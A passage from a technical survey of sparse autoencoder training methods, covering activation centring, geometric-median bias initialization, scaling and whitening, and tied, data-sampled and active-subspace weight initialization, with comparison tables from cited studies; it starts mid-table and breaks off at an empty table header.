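| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centred SAE with 2,048 latents found more concepts than the uncentred one with 8,192. Quadrupling the number of latents in the uncentred SAE added only 12 concepts, which fits the finding that most of its latents are dead. On synthetic data with γ = 40, where the true directions are known, the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest latent was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

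Scaling each token separately was a poor substitute for centring. Simon and colleagues applied LayerNorm to the activations before training and rescaled each one to length √d. On ESM3, this cut the dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE found fewer concepts than the uncentred baseline. On synthetic data, LayerNorm made the true directions harder to recover. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each token's own coordinates, not the mean of each coordinate across tokens, so the offset stays. There may be fewer dead latents because the activations are smaller, so the bias doesn't have to change as much. Simon and colleagues credit this rescaling to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. But that paper multiplied the whole dataset by one number, so the LayerNorm result isn't evidence against its method.

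### Mean or median

The arithmetic mean can be a bad choice of centre because a few tokens with extreme activations can pull it far from where most activations lie. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, is much less sensitive to these tokens because its definition doesn't square the distances. Simon and colleagues compute it from just 500 tokens.

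On 15 of their 19 models, the two centres nearly coincided. On the other four, the arithmetic mean was 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. For each of these models, the table gives the share of latents that were dead at initialization in the layer where the choice mattered most:

| Model and layer | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
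| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

On three of the four models, centring on the arithmetic mean was worse than not centring at all. Filtering out extreme tokens before computing the mean should help for the same reason, and trimmed means did give almost the same results as the geometric median.

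### Where centring helps little or is not enough

Most language models have a low γ and gain little from centring. Centring hardly changed the results for GPT-2 and Pythia in the runs of Simon and colleagues, who were able to train SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their collection. Some of these models do start with dead latents. In the last GPT-2 layer they tested, 32.7% of latents were dead at initialization without centring and none with it. Their GPT-2 training runs used a middle layer, so those runs don't show whether training would have revived these latents. Their collection contains only GPT-2, two Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT, so the result is weak evidence about larger and newer language models. Measuring γ takes one pass over a batch of activations and is safer than assuming it is low.

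Centring leaves many dead latents when a network's activations vary mostly along a few directions. For Evo1, a genomic model, 73% of latents were still dead at initialization after centring, because 4 of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Whitening, which equalizes the variance across directions, eliminated these dead latents. Centring also doesn't prevent latents from dying later under a strong sparsity penalty or a high learning rate.

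The results for other activation functions are less clear. With centring, JumpReLU SAEs on the vision model DINOv2-L went from 62.8% dead latents to none. Centred JumpReLU SAEs on AlphaFold3 and Evo1 also had no dead latents, but they kept more than 640 latents active per token when the target was 64. An SAE can easily avoid dead latents by keeping far more latents active than its target, so these two results don't count as successes.

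### How recipes set the biases

The main published recipes differ in whether the encoder subtracts b_pre and in how they initialize the biases. In the recipes that don't subtract b_pre, the decoder still adds a learned vector to the reconstruction, which the table lists as the decoder bias.

| Recipe | Does the encoder subtract b_pre? | Where b_pre or the decoder bias starts | Evidence for the choice |
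|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Yes | Geometric median | Toy problems |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Geometric median | Disclosed only |
| Lieberum and colleagues | During training only | Zero | Disclosed only |
| Conerly and colleagues, April 2024 | No | Zero | Disclosed only |
| Conerly and colleagues, January 2025 | No | Zero, with b_enc calibrated | Disclosed only |
| Simon and colleagues | Yes | Geometric median | Ablation on 19 models |

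Bricken and colleagues introduced the pre-encoder bias, b_pre, after experiments on toy problems, where they could not get the results they expected until they added a learned bias to the encoder's input and the decoder's output. They listed it first among their changes to the standard autoencoder, in rough order of importance. Starting b_pre at the geometric median also made their recipe robust to a high γ, although they didn't present it that way.

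Gao and colleagues also started b_pre at the median. They note that its learning rate should in theory grow in proportion to the size of the activations, but that in practice an extremely wide range of values worked with little effect on quality. This is unsurprising, since a bias that starts at the median has little distance to move. The learning rate might matter more if b_pre started at zero on a network with a high γ.

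Subtracting b_pre doesn't let an SAE represent anything new. Lieberum and colleagues use it during training and then fold it into the encoder bias:

```
W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc  =  W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_pre)
```

The released SAE then takes raw activations without subtracting anything and gives the same output. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* follows the same procedure when fine-tuning these SAEs, so the practice was still in use in October 2026. Since the two forms are equivalent, b_pre can only affect training.

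Anthropic researchers found that subtracting b_pre can harm training. In a February 2024 note, Templeton, Batson and Henighan examined latents in the autoencoders of Bricken and colleagues that fired extremely rarely and had no clear meaning. Some neurons in the language model were only weakly active over the whole dataset, and subtracting b_pre gave these inputs a steady nonzero value. If a latent's weights on them had the opposite sign, they acted as an extra negative bias. Whenever the L1 penalty pushed a latent's activation down, it both lowered b_enc and increased the magnitude of these weights.

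Two months later, Conerly and colleagues published a recipe in which the encoder no longer subtracts b_pre and both biases start at zero. At the end of training, under 1% of latents were dead, meaning they hadn't fired in 10 million tokens, and the recipe needed no special method for reviving them. This result doesn't show that removing b_pre helped, because the recipe changed several things at once. Conerly and colleagues thought the most important change was to how the loss handles the length of the decoder columns.

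The frozen-bias experiment suggests that this recipe would be risky on a network with a high γ. If the encoder doesn't subtract b_pre, no shared bias can raise a latent whose pre-activation is always negative, and the latent's own b_enc gets no gradient. Such latents would stay dead unless another part of the training setup revived them. Conerly and colleagues trained their autoencoders on language models, where this problem is usually mild.

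### Calibrating the encoder bias

By January 2025, Conerly and colleagues had changed where b_enc starts. They run a sample of activations through the encoder and pick a constant for each latent so that it fires on a fraction 10,000/n of tokens. For an SAE with n = 131,072 latents, this is

```
10,000 / 131,072 ≈ 0.076
```

so each latent starts out firing on about 7.6% of tokens, or one in 13. With a million latents, the figure would be 1%. In every case about 10,000 latents fire per token at the start, far more than in a finished SAE, and the sparsity penalty has to reduce the number during training. The rule needs more than 10,000 latents to make sense, so it can't apply to an SAE with 8,192.

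One way to choose the initial b_enc is to compute w·x on the sample and find the value q that 7.6% of tokens exceed. The recipe learns the logarithm of the JumpReLU threshold and starts it at 0.1, so the threshold starts at e^0.1, or about 1.1. Setting b_enc to 1.1 − q makes exactly those tokens cross the threshold. For example, suppose a latent's constant term w·μ is −10 and its varying term is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The value that 7.6% of tokens exceed is 1.43 standard deviations above the mean, so q is −8.57 and b_enc starts at about 9.67. Without this bias the latent would almost never fire, but with it the latent fires on 7.6% of tokens, like every other latent.

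The calibration therefore cancels w·μ for each latent separately, without the SAE having to learn μ. The decoder bias still starts at zero, though, so live latents have to reconstruct the mean at first, whereas a b_pre that starts at the centre of the activations supplies it from the first step. Conerly and colleagues think the calibration is important for avoiding dead latents, but they don't report a run without it.

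Among these recipes, only Gao and colleagues ablated b_enc directly. Their TopK SAE on GPT-2 small, with about 131,000 latents and k = 32, reached the same final error without it. TopK makes b_enc less necessary because choosing the k largest pre-activations effectively sets a new threshold for each token. A ReLU SAE has no such per-token threshold, so it depends more on b_enc. The ablation also used a model with a low γ and initialized b_pre to the geometric median, so b_enc had no large offset to correct.

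## Scaling and whitening the activations

Centring shifts the activations without changing the scale or shape of their distribution. Researchers can also scale the activations by one number for the whole dataset or by a different number for each token. Whitening rescales different directions by different amounts so that the activations have equal variance in every direction.

### Why the meaning of λ depends on scale

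Suppose a researcher multiplies every activation by a constant c. An SAE can match this exactly if it keeps both weight matrices and multiplies its biases by c. Every latent value and every reconstruction then grows by c too. With w_i for decoder column i, the L1 loss on the scaled data is

```
L = ‖cx − cx̂‖² + λ Σ c z_i ‖w_i‖
  = c² ( ‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/c) Σ z_i ‖w_i‖ )
```

The factor c² doesn't change which weights minimize the loss, so a coefficient of λ on the scaled activations acts like λ/c on the original ones. If the activations triple in size, λ has to triple to keep the same balance between accuracy and sparsity.

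Shrinkage depends on scale for the same reason. The L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 from a latent's value whatever its size, so at λ = 1 a true value of 1 shrinks by 50%, but a true value of 10 shrinks by only 5%.

A penalty on the number of active latents is even more sensitive to scale. Multiplying the activations by c multiplies the squared error by c² but leaves the count unchanged, so λ acts like λ/c². TopK has no λ, and its best solution is the same at any scale, though scale still affects how quickly b_pre can learn the mean.

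### One constant for the whole dataset

Conerly and colleagues multiply the activations by a single constant so that their average norm is √d. They wanted a given λ to have the same effect for language models of different sizes, and they suggest 5 as a default. McDougall and colleagues instead scale the activations to a mean squared length of 1, which makes them shorter by a factor of about √d. For Gemma 2 2B, where d is 2,304 and √d is 48, a λ of 5 under the first convention corresponds to about 0.1 under the second.

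How well the same λ works across models depends on how L0 changes with model size. Suppose k latents are active (L0 = k), with equal values and nearly orthogonal directions. If the activation has length √d, each value is √(d/k) and the L1 sum is √(dk). The ratio of the L1 sum to the squared length is √(k/d), which is the same across models only if L0 grows in proportion to d. If the activation is scaled to length 1 instead, the ratio is √k, which is the same across models if L0 is.

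In practice λ still needs tuning. Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on three sets of activations from small models, all scaled to √d. At λ = 5, L0 was 39 for the neurons of a one-layer model, 70 for the neurons of a four-layer model, and 33 for the four-layer model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. At λ = 2, L0 ranged from 82 to 264.

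Multiplying the activations by a single constant c preserves angles and relative lengths, and it is easy to undo. Dividing the SAE's biases by c gives an SAE that takes raw activations and reconstructs them at their original scale. The recipe in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) ends with a similar step, which incorporates the mean and standard deviation of the first buffer of activations into the weights.

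### Scaling each token separately

Gao and colleagues apply LayerNorm without its learned parameters to each activation, but rescale the result to length 1 instead of √d. They compute the reconstruction error on these rescaled vectors.

Per-token scaling gives every token equal weight in the squared error, so tokens with large activation norms don't dominate. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's activation norm is more than 10 times that of later tokens, and Gao and colleagues believe that reducing the weight on first tokens is one of the main effects of the scaling.

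Per-token scaling also changes the L1 penalty. Dividing a token by its norm is the substitution above with c = 1/‖x‖, so in the original units the token's effective coefficient is λ‖x‖. Tokens of different norms then lose about the same share of their latent values to shrinkage, whereas with one constant for the dataset, tokens with small norms lose a larger share.

The argument for discarding an activation's length is that each attention or MLP block in most language models normalizes its input, so two activations that differ only in length have nearly the same effect on the next block. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the norms of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms, measured by KL divergence. However, the residual stream does carry length,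 which determines how much later additions can change its direction. Researchers therefore have to save each token's norm and coordinate average and restore them before putting a reconstruction back into the model.

Delisle and Tan compared several kinds of preprocessing on TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and found that per-token scaling did not improve reconstruction much. They centred all activations first and undid the scaling before measuring error. On GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, per-token scaling changed the error outside the first principal component by less than 1.5%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised that error from 0.32 to 0.47 and the language model's prediction loss from 2.50 to 2.66. Measuring error in the original units puts per-token scaling at some disadvantage, because tokens with large activation norms then count for more than they did in training.

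They also tried training without tokens whose activation norms were more than 10 times the median. On GPT-2, the resulting SAE did as well as the standard one on ordinary tokens. Over all tokens, though, its normalized MSE was 3.5, far worse than always predicting the mean.

Published reconstruction scores are hard to compare when laboratories scale activations differently. Delisle and Tan evaluated one of OpenAI's released GPT-2 SAEs in two ways. In the original units, the error outside the first principal component was 10.9 times the total error, while on the normalized activations it was 1.03 times the total.

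Naihin and Stambler change how much an activation's norm affects which latents are active, without rescaling the data. An ordinary pre-activation is the product of the encoder row's norm, the input's norm and the cosine of the angle between them. Under BatchTopK, tokens with large norms therefore get a disproportionate share of the active latents. Their encoder replaces the input norm with ‖x − b_pre‖ᵃ, where a is learned. At a = 0 only the cosine matters, and a = 1 gives the ordinary pre-activation. The decoder must still reconstruct the activation at its original norm.

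They tested this on Qwen3-8B with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens. Both encoders explained about 77% of the variance. In sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent identifies a labelled concept, accuracy rose from 0.667 with the ordinary encoder to 0.808 with the new one. The learned exponent settled at 0.26. Fixing it at zero made training collapse, so reconstruction seems to need some information about length. The ordinary encoder did better at detecting sentiment, where length may be informative.

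Giving long and short tokens equal weight in the loss, while keeping the ordinary encoder, barely narrowed the gap. This suggests that the benefit came from how the SAE selects latents. The cosine score also helped under per-token TopK, but by 5 to 7 percentage points instead of about 14.

### PCA whitening

Scaling by one number leaves the activations stretched along some directions. PCA whitening removes the stretching. It takes five steps:

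1. Collect a sample of activations and subtract their mean μ.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together.
3. Decompose it as Σ = E D Eᵀ. The columns of E are the principal components, and the diagonal entries v_j of D are the variances along them.
4. Transform each activation into y = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ). This rotates the activation onto the principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. A small constant ε added to each v_j prevents division by almost zero.
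5. Train the SAE on y, then map its output back with E D^(1/2) and add μ.

The coordinates of y are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the loss is also computed on y, it becomes

```
‖y − ŷ‖² = Σ_j (error along component j)² / v_j
```

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so a direction that had 1,000 times the variance of another no longer dominates the loss. Whitening also discards the information about which directions vary most, and the SAE is then trained to reconstruct the low-variance directions just as faithfully as the others.

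Whitening is standard in classical sparse coding because it simplifies the problem. If an unknown d × d matrix mixes d independent sources of equal variance, only a rotation remains to be found after whitening. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) illustrates this with a simulation of two sources in two dimensions. The sparsest solutions often missed the true directions before whitening and aligned with them afterwards. This result is only suggestive for SAEs, which have many more latents than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the true directions orthogonal.

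Their main experiment used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They trained each of 12 ReLU and 8 TopK settings with and without whitening, on 500 million tokens, and scored the results on SAEBench:

| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
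| Sparse probing, best latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a confounding signal, such as gender when predicting profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class. For TopK, neither score changed significantly.

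Whitening lowered loss recovered and explained variance for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The share of performance lost more than doubled for ReLU and roughly tripled for TopK, though the drop in loss recovered looks small. Saraswatula and Klindt suggest that whitening makes the SAE use capacity on directions that are mostly noise. But they also say they map the output back to the original space before computing the loss, which would keep the original weighting of errors, so it isn't clear how much of the decline their suggestion explains.

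The TopK results are stronger evidence than the ReLU results. The ReLU runs used the same λ values with and without whitening, although whitening changes the scale of the data. The reported averages don't include L0, so part of the ReLU gain could come from a different sparsity. The largest improvement, 372% on targeted probe perturbation, starts from a score near zero, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below the ordinary TopK ones. Sparse probing is the only metric that improved significantly for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

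Delisle and Tan later tested whitening on four models, measuring reconstruction in the original units. The table gives the normalized MSE outside the first principal component, averaged over three seeds:

| Preprocessing | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.198 | 0.323 |
| Per-token scaling | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.195 | 0.474 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
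| First component removed | 0.134 | 0.219 | 0.195 | 0.202 |

Whitening made a large difference only on Qwen, where it cut this error by 39.4% but multiplied the total error by 2.4. Their own remedy, removing the first principal component, reduced the error outside that direction almost as much and also lowered the total error. The two methods probably gave similar results there because of ε, which they set to 0.0001 times the largest variance. On Qwen, that is roughly 300 times the average variance of the other directions, so their transform mostly shrinks the first component and leaves the others in proportion to each other. These results don't contradict the gains in sparse probing, which this comparison didn't measure.

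### Latents that die because variance is concentrated

Whitening also fixes a cause of dead latents that centring leaves in place. After centring, a latent with encoder row w has a pre-activation whose variance across tokens is

```
Var(w·x) = Σ_j v_j (w·e_j)²
```

where e_j is the j-th principal component. If the variances v_j are similar, random rows all get similar variances and compete fairly for the top k. If a few components hold nearly all the variance, a latent can compete only if its row happens to line up with them. Pre-activations also rise and fall together, since all of them depend on the same few signals. A latent that follows the same pattern as a stronger one peaks on the same tokens and never outranks it.

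Evo1 is the extreme case, with almost all of its variance along four components. Simon and colleagues found that all the latents still dead after centring were dead-by-TopK, and that about 58% of Evo1's latents were dead even after training. Whitening removes these dead latents at initialization, whereas Z-scoring, which rescales each coordinate to unit variance, only cut their share from 73% to 49% because it leaves the coordinates correlated.

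Full whitening may not be necessary. Simon and colleagues replaced each variance v_j with v_j^(1−α), so that α = 0 means centring only and α = 1 means full whitening. On Evo1, dead latents at initialization fell steadily as α rose and reached zero at about α = 0.6, which preserves some of the original differences in variance between directions. They didn't report whether SAEs trained this way learn better latents. Active Subspace Initialization is an alternative that changes the starting weights instead of the data.

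To predict where centring will be insufficient, they use the effective rank of the covariance:

```
effective rank = exp( −Σ_j p_j ln p_j ),   p_j = v_j / Σ_i v_i
```

It equals d when all components have the same variance and 1 when a single component holds everything. Evo1's is about 3. Their rule of thumb is that below about 2% of d, centring alone leaves many latents dead and the activations need whitening. They give results for the worst layer of each of their 19 models. These are the nine with the lowest effective rank:

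| Model and layer | Effective rank, % of d | Dead after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07 | 73.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12 | 23.5% |
| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | 1.22 | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30 | 2.3% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44 | 20.8% |
| ProGen2-base, layer 1 | 1.44 | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80 | 0.0% |
| ProGen2-large, layer 1 | 1.85 | 0.5% |
| DINOv3-B, layer 1 | 2.85 | 1.0% |

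A layer below the 2% cut-off is at risk of having many dead latents but won't necessarily have them. No layer above 2% had more than 1% of its latents dead after centring, but three of the eight below it were also fine. A cut-off of 1.5% would have wrongly flagged only one layer. The rule comes from these same 19 layers, so it needs testing on others. These figures describe untrained SAEs, and dead shares of 20% to 25% are easier to recover from during training than Evo1's 73%.

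Researchers should compute the effective rank after applying LayerNorm to each token, as Simon and colleagues do, because a few tokens with very large norms can make ordinary activations look low-rank. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found 99.7% of the variance along a single direction, but only 2.9% after excluding the 0.8% of tokens with extreme norms. Without this step, a researcher would whiten that layer to fix a problem that filtering or per-token scaling already solves. In the five language models Simon and colleagues measured, the lowest effective rank was about 20% of d, so dead latents caused by low-rank activations seem to be mainly a problem for protein, genomic and vision models.

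## Initial weights of the encoder and decoder

Centring and whitening change the data so that more latents start alive. The starting weights also determine which inputs a latent fires on and what it adds to the reconstruction when it does. Researchers choose the directions and lengths of the encoder rows and decoder columns, and whether the rows match the columns.

### Tied initialization

In a tied initialization, each encoder row starts parallel to its decoder column. Let w be a decoder column of length 1, let a·w be the matching encoder row, with a > 0, and let u = x − b_pre be the centred activation. If b_enc is zero and the latent fires, it has the value a(w·u) and adds a(w·u)w to the reconstruction. Taken alone, it changes the squared error from ‖u‖² to

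```
‖u − a(w·u)w‖²  =  ‖u‖² − a(2 − a)(w·u)²
```

The error falls for any a between 0 and 2, and at a = 1 the latent removes the whole component of u along w. This holds even if w is a random direction, so every latent that fires is useful before training begins.

If the encoder row is instead an independent random vector e, the error becomes

```
‖u‖² − 2(e·u)(w·u) + (e·u)²
```

The latent fires when e·u is positive, but w·u is as likely to be negative as positive. The middle term of the squared error therefore averages to zero, and the typical latent increases the error by (e·u)². Where w·u is negative, the gradient pushes the latent's value down, and a latent pushed down on most of its tokens can stop firing altogether. A latent that survives eventually becomes aligned, because the decoder gradient turns its column towards the inputs it fires on. Tied initialization avoids this stage by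 starting with the encoder and decoder directions already aligned.

Gao and colleagues did not directly test that argument, which treats one latent at a time, but they did measure how tied initialization performed. On GPT-2 small with k = 32, up to 90% of 2 million latents died without countermeasures. They attribute most of the improvement to tied initialization combined with the AuxK loss, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of tying. In runs with one or both methods, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell. In a separate ablation with about 131,000 latents, tying substantially improved the MSE. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, used both methods and finished with 7% dead.

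### Why the weights do not stay tied

An earlier approach kept the encoder equal to the decoder's transpose throughout training. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained each autoencoder on 10 to 50 million activation vectors, according to their summary post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*. Permanent tying halves the number of weight parameters and guarantees that each latent reads and writes the same direction.

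The drawback is that the best direction for detecting a concept often differs from the best one for reconstructing it. Suppose two concepts have directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. When only the second is present, at strength 1, a tied latent for the first has a pre-activation of 0.8. A bias of −0.8 would silence it, but would also cut its value on true matches from 1 to 0.2. An untied encoder can use a different row:

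```
e₁ = (w₁ − 0.8 w₂) / 0.36
```

This row gives 1 on w₁ and 0 on w₂, so the latent needs no negative bias. The row's cosine similarity with the latent's decoder column is only 0.6. It is 1.67 times as long as the tied row, so it picks up more noise from unrelated directions.

Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder columns in trained autoencoders had encoder rows offset from those columns in a way that reduced crosstalk. They concluded that separate weights increase what an autoencoder can represent. Most later recipes tie the weights only at the start, but there is still an argument for tying them permanently. An untied encoder can learn to keep a general latent inactive wherever a more specific latent already covers the input, which leaves gaps in a latent that otherwise looks interpretable. Some researchers who found such gaps in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs have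 suggested trying tied weights again.

### How long the starting weights should be

Many latents fire at once in an untrained ReLU SAE, and their contributions add up. Let the encoder rows have length ℓ_e and the decoder columns length ℓ_d, with matching random directions and all biases at zero. About half the latents fire on any token. A random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with x, so each active latent adds ℓ_e ℓ_d / d times x on average, plus a part at right angles to x that largely cancels across latents. The total is

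```
x̂ ≈ (n/2) · (ℓ_e ℓ_d / d) · x
```

In their April 2024 recipe, Conerly and colleagues set W_enc = W_decᵀ and give the columns a length between 0.05 and 1, with 0.1 as the usual choice. At 0.1 the reconstruction is about 0.005·n/d times x. The table applies the formula to three recipes at d = 512:

| Recipe | ℓ_e | ℓ_d | x̂ / x at n = 131,072 | x̂ / x at n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conerly and colleagues, April 2024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 10 |
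| McDougall and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Conerly and colleagues, January 2025, biases at zero | 0.58·d/n | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A reconstruction 1.3 times too long leaves an error of about 9% of the squared length of x. At 10 times too long, the error is about 85 times the squared length of x, far worse than outputting zero. Conerly and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that the initial reconstruction loss grew with the number of latents. They said this might cause trouble at sufficiently large sizes, and that a better initialization might let them drop gradient clipping. They also called their choice of column length unprincipled. For a ReLU SAE with biases at zero, the column length that makes x̂ match x is √(2d/n). This is 0.088 for the smaller SAE and 0.031, below their range, for the larger one.

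Their January 2025 recipe draws each decoder entry uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, which gives columns of length about 1/√3, or 0.58. It then sets

```
W_enc = (d/n) · W_decᵀ
```

The factor of n from the sum over latents cancels the 1/n in the encoder, and d also cancels, so the initial reconstruction is x/6 for any n and d.

However, the recipe's calibrated encoder bias changes the total. The scaled rows are so short that the pre-activations barely vary, so each of the 10,000 or so active latents is just above its threshold. At d = 512, the starting threshold of about 1.1 makes the first reconstruction roughly 23 times too long with 131,072 latents and 33 times too long with a million. If the note's 0.1 is the threshold itself and not its logarithm, which seems more likely to be the intention, the reconstruction is about 2 and 3 times too long. In both cases, its length grows by about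 40% when n grows eightfold, compared with a factor of eight under the April rule.

Short encoder rows can also lose their initial directions within the first few training steps. With d = 512 and 131,072 latents, a typical encoder weight starts near 0.0001, and each Adam step changes it by about the learning rate, which is 0.0002 by default in this recipe. Under the April recipe, a typical weight was 0.0044 and the default learning rate was 0.00005, so the same change would take about 90 steps. Conerly and colleagues don't report how much of the tied initialization remains in either case.

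TopK largely avoids the scale problem because only k latents contribute to the reconstruction, the ones whose directions are closest to that of the input x. In the SAE that Gao and colleagues used in their ablation, with d = 768, n = 131,072 and k = 32, these latents have an average squared cosine of about 0.018 with x. If encoder rows and decoder columns have length 1, the first reconstruction is about 0.96 times as long as x. With n eight times as large, it would be about 1.14 times as long.

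This probably explains why their rule for matching the size of the reconstruction to the input made no difference in tied SAEs. It would have lengthened unit rows by only about 4%. PyTorch's default, which they used for their baseline models, gives rows of length 0.58, already close to the 0.64 that minimizes the initial error. Their rule is theoretically justified only for an infinitely wide SAE, where all k active latents point along the input and rows of length 1/k reproduce it exactly.

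Researchers can also search for the decoder column length. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, try a range of lengths, copy each decoder into the encoder, and keep the length that gives the lowest reconstruction loss before training starts. They found that the exact length had little effect within a reasonable range, and that the uniform draw of Conerly and colleagues gave similar results. The library from their team, OpenMOSS, offers the search as an option, and its *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)* guide recommends turning it on, along with a geometric-median decoder bias and an encoder bias set from the mean pre-activations. The search takes little compute and, unlike the formula above, accounts for the real activations and activation function.

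McDougall and colleagues' Gemma Scope 2 recipe starts with a far larger overshoot than any other in the table, yet Google released a full set of SAEs trained with it. A bad initial scale evidently doesn't ruin a run that has a learning-rate warm-up. It may require more steps or make training less stable, but published ablations don't show by how much.

### Starting from sampled activations

Activations are sums of the directions that the SAE is supposed to find, so a sampled activation should be a better first guess than a random vector, which contains no information about the data.

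Pierre Peigné tested this on synthetic data in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*. He compressed 256, 512 or 1,024 known directions into 128 dimensions and gave the SAE one latent per direction. He measured mean max cosine similarity, which is the similarity between each true direction and its closest latent, averaged over the true directions. Before any training, initializing from raw data samples scored about 0.65, while orthogonal initialization, a standard random method, scored less than 0.30.

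The data start did not keep its lead. It reached 0.95 sooner than orthogonal initialization with 256 and 1,024 directions but not with 512, and orthogonal initialization was faster from 0.95 to 0.99 in all three cases. Peigné suspected that rare directions were missing from the sample or hidden behind common ones. The first explanation is plausible, because a direction that is active on one token in a million has about a 12% chance of appearing in 131,072 sampled activations.

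Peigné then tried to include rare directions on purpose, by picking outliers or by clustering the data and subtracting each cluster's centre from a sample. The best variant reached 0.99 about 10% sooner than orthogonal initialization. But the results were inconsistent. Outlier selection beat orthogonal initialization when outliers made up 10% or 20% of the latents but not 15%, and Peigné warned readers not to conclude much from the results.

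Synthetic data may also make the method look better than it is. If an activation contains m equally strong, nearly orthogonal directions, its cosine similarity with each one is 1/√m. A score of 0.65 corresponds to two or three directions per activation. With 50 directions, which is closer to what SAEs find in language models, the similarity is 0.14. That is still about double the 0.07 that the best of 131,072 random vectors would reach at d = 4,096.

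Two years later Anthropic researchers reported gains on a real model. In an October 2025 note, Bhargava, Gurnee and colleagues describe Data Point Initialization:

1. Sample n activations and subtract their mean μ.
2. Blend each one with a random vector r: w = s(x − μ) + (1 − s)r.
3. Use the blended vectors as encoder rows and copy the transpose into the decoder.

They used s = 0.8 for SAEs. On a pretrained-only version of Claude Haiku 4.5, their largest SAE, with 524,000 latents, had about 17% lower L0 and about 4% lower MSE than with the ordinary initialization. Both measures improved, so the SAE didn't trade accuracy for sparsity. For a weakly causal crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works on several layers at once, they used s = 0.4, which lowered L0 by about 1% and MSE by 2.3%. More elaborate sampling schemes didn't consistently do better.

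The note is informal and reports neither dead latents nor variation between seeds. The blend is also hard to transfer to other setups, because the relative size of its random part depends on how the activations are scaled. If r comes from Kaiming initialization with a length of about 1.4, and activations have length √d, as in the January 2025 recipe, then at d = 4,096 and s = 0.8 the random part is about half a percent as long as the data part. With activations scaled to length 1, it would be about a third as long. Stevens, whose guide repeats the recipe, takes the two values of s as a sign that no single value suits every case. Anyone copying the method should first scale both vectors to the same length or tune s again.

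### Active Subspace Initialization

Initializing latents at individual activations places them where the data is dense. Wang and colleagues use a weaker constraint, choosing random starting directions within the part of the space where the activations vary most. They developed the method for attention outputs, the vectors that an attention layer adds to the residual stream.

Attention outputs are hard to train on. Wang and colleagues estimate that their effective rank is about 60% of the activation dimension d, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and MLP outputs. These percentages aren't comparable with the 2% rule of Simon and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues compute effective rank from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, rather than from variances. For example, two components with variances of 100 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.06 by variance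 but 1.36 by singular value.

Wang and colleagues found far more dead latents in SAEs trained on attention outputs than in SAEs trained on the residual stream. On layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and k = 64, about 76% of latents were dead for attention outputs and 0.06% for the residual stream. On layer 15, the figures were 55% and 8%. They count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. All their SAEs start with tied weights, so tied initialization alone doesn't prevent dead latents.

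Active Subspace Initialization changes the start in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean from a sample of activations and compute a singular value decomposition.
2. Keep the top d_init singular vectors as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Draw random decoder columns and project them: W_dec ← V Vᵀ W_dec.
4. Set W_enc = W_decᵀ.

The projection removes the part of each encoder row that lies in directions where the activations barely vary. That part would make it harder for the latent to reach the top k.

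The main experiment used attention outputs from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, with 32,768 latents, 800 million tokens and d_init = 768. Each figure is a mean over three seeds:

| k | Dead, TopK alone | Dead, AuxK | Dead, active subspace | MSE, TopK alone | MSE, AuxK | MSE, active subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
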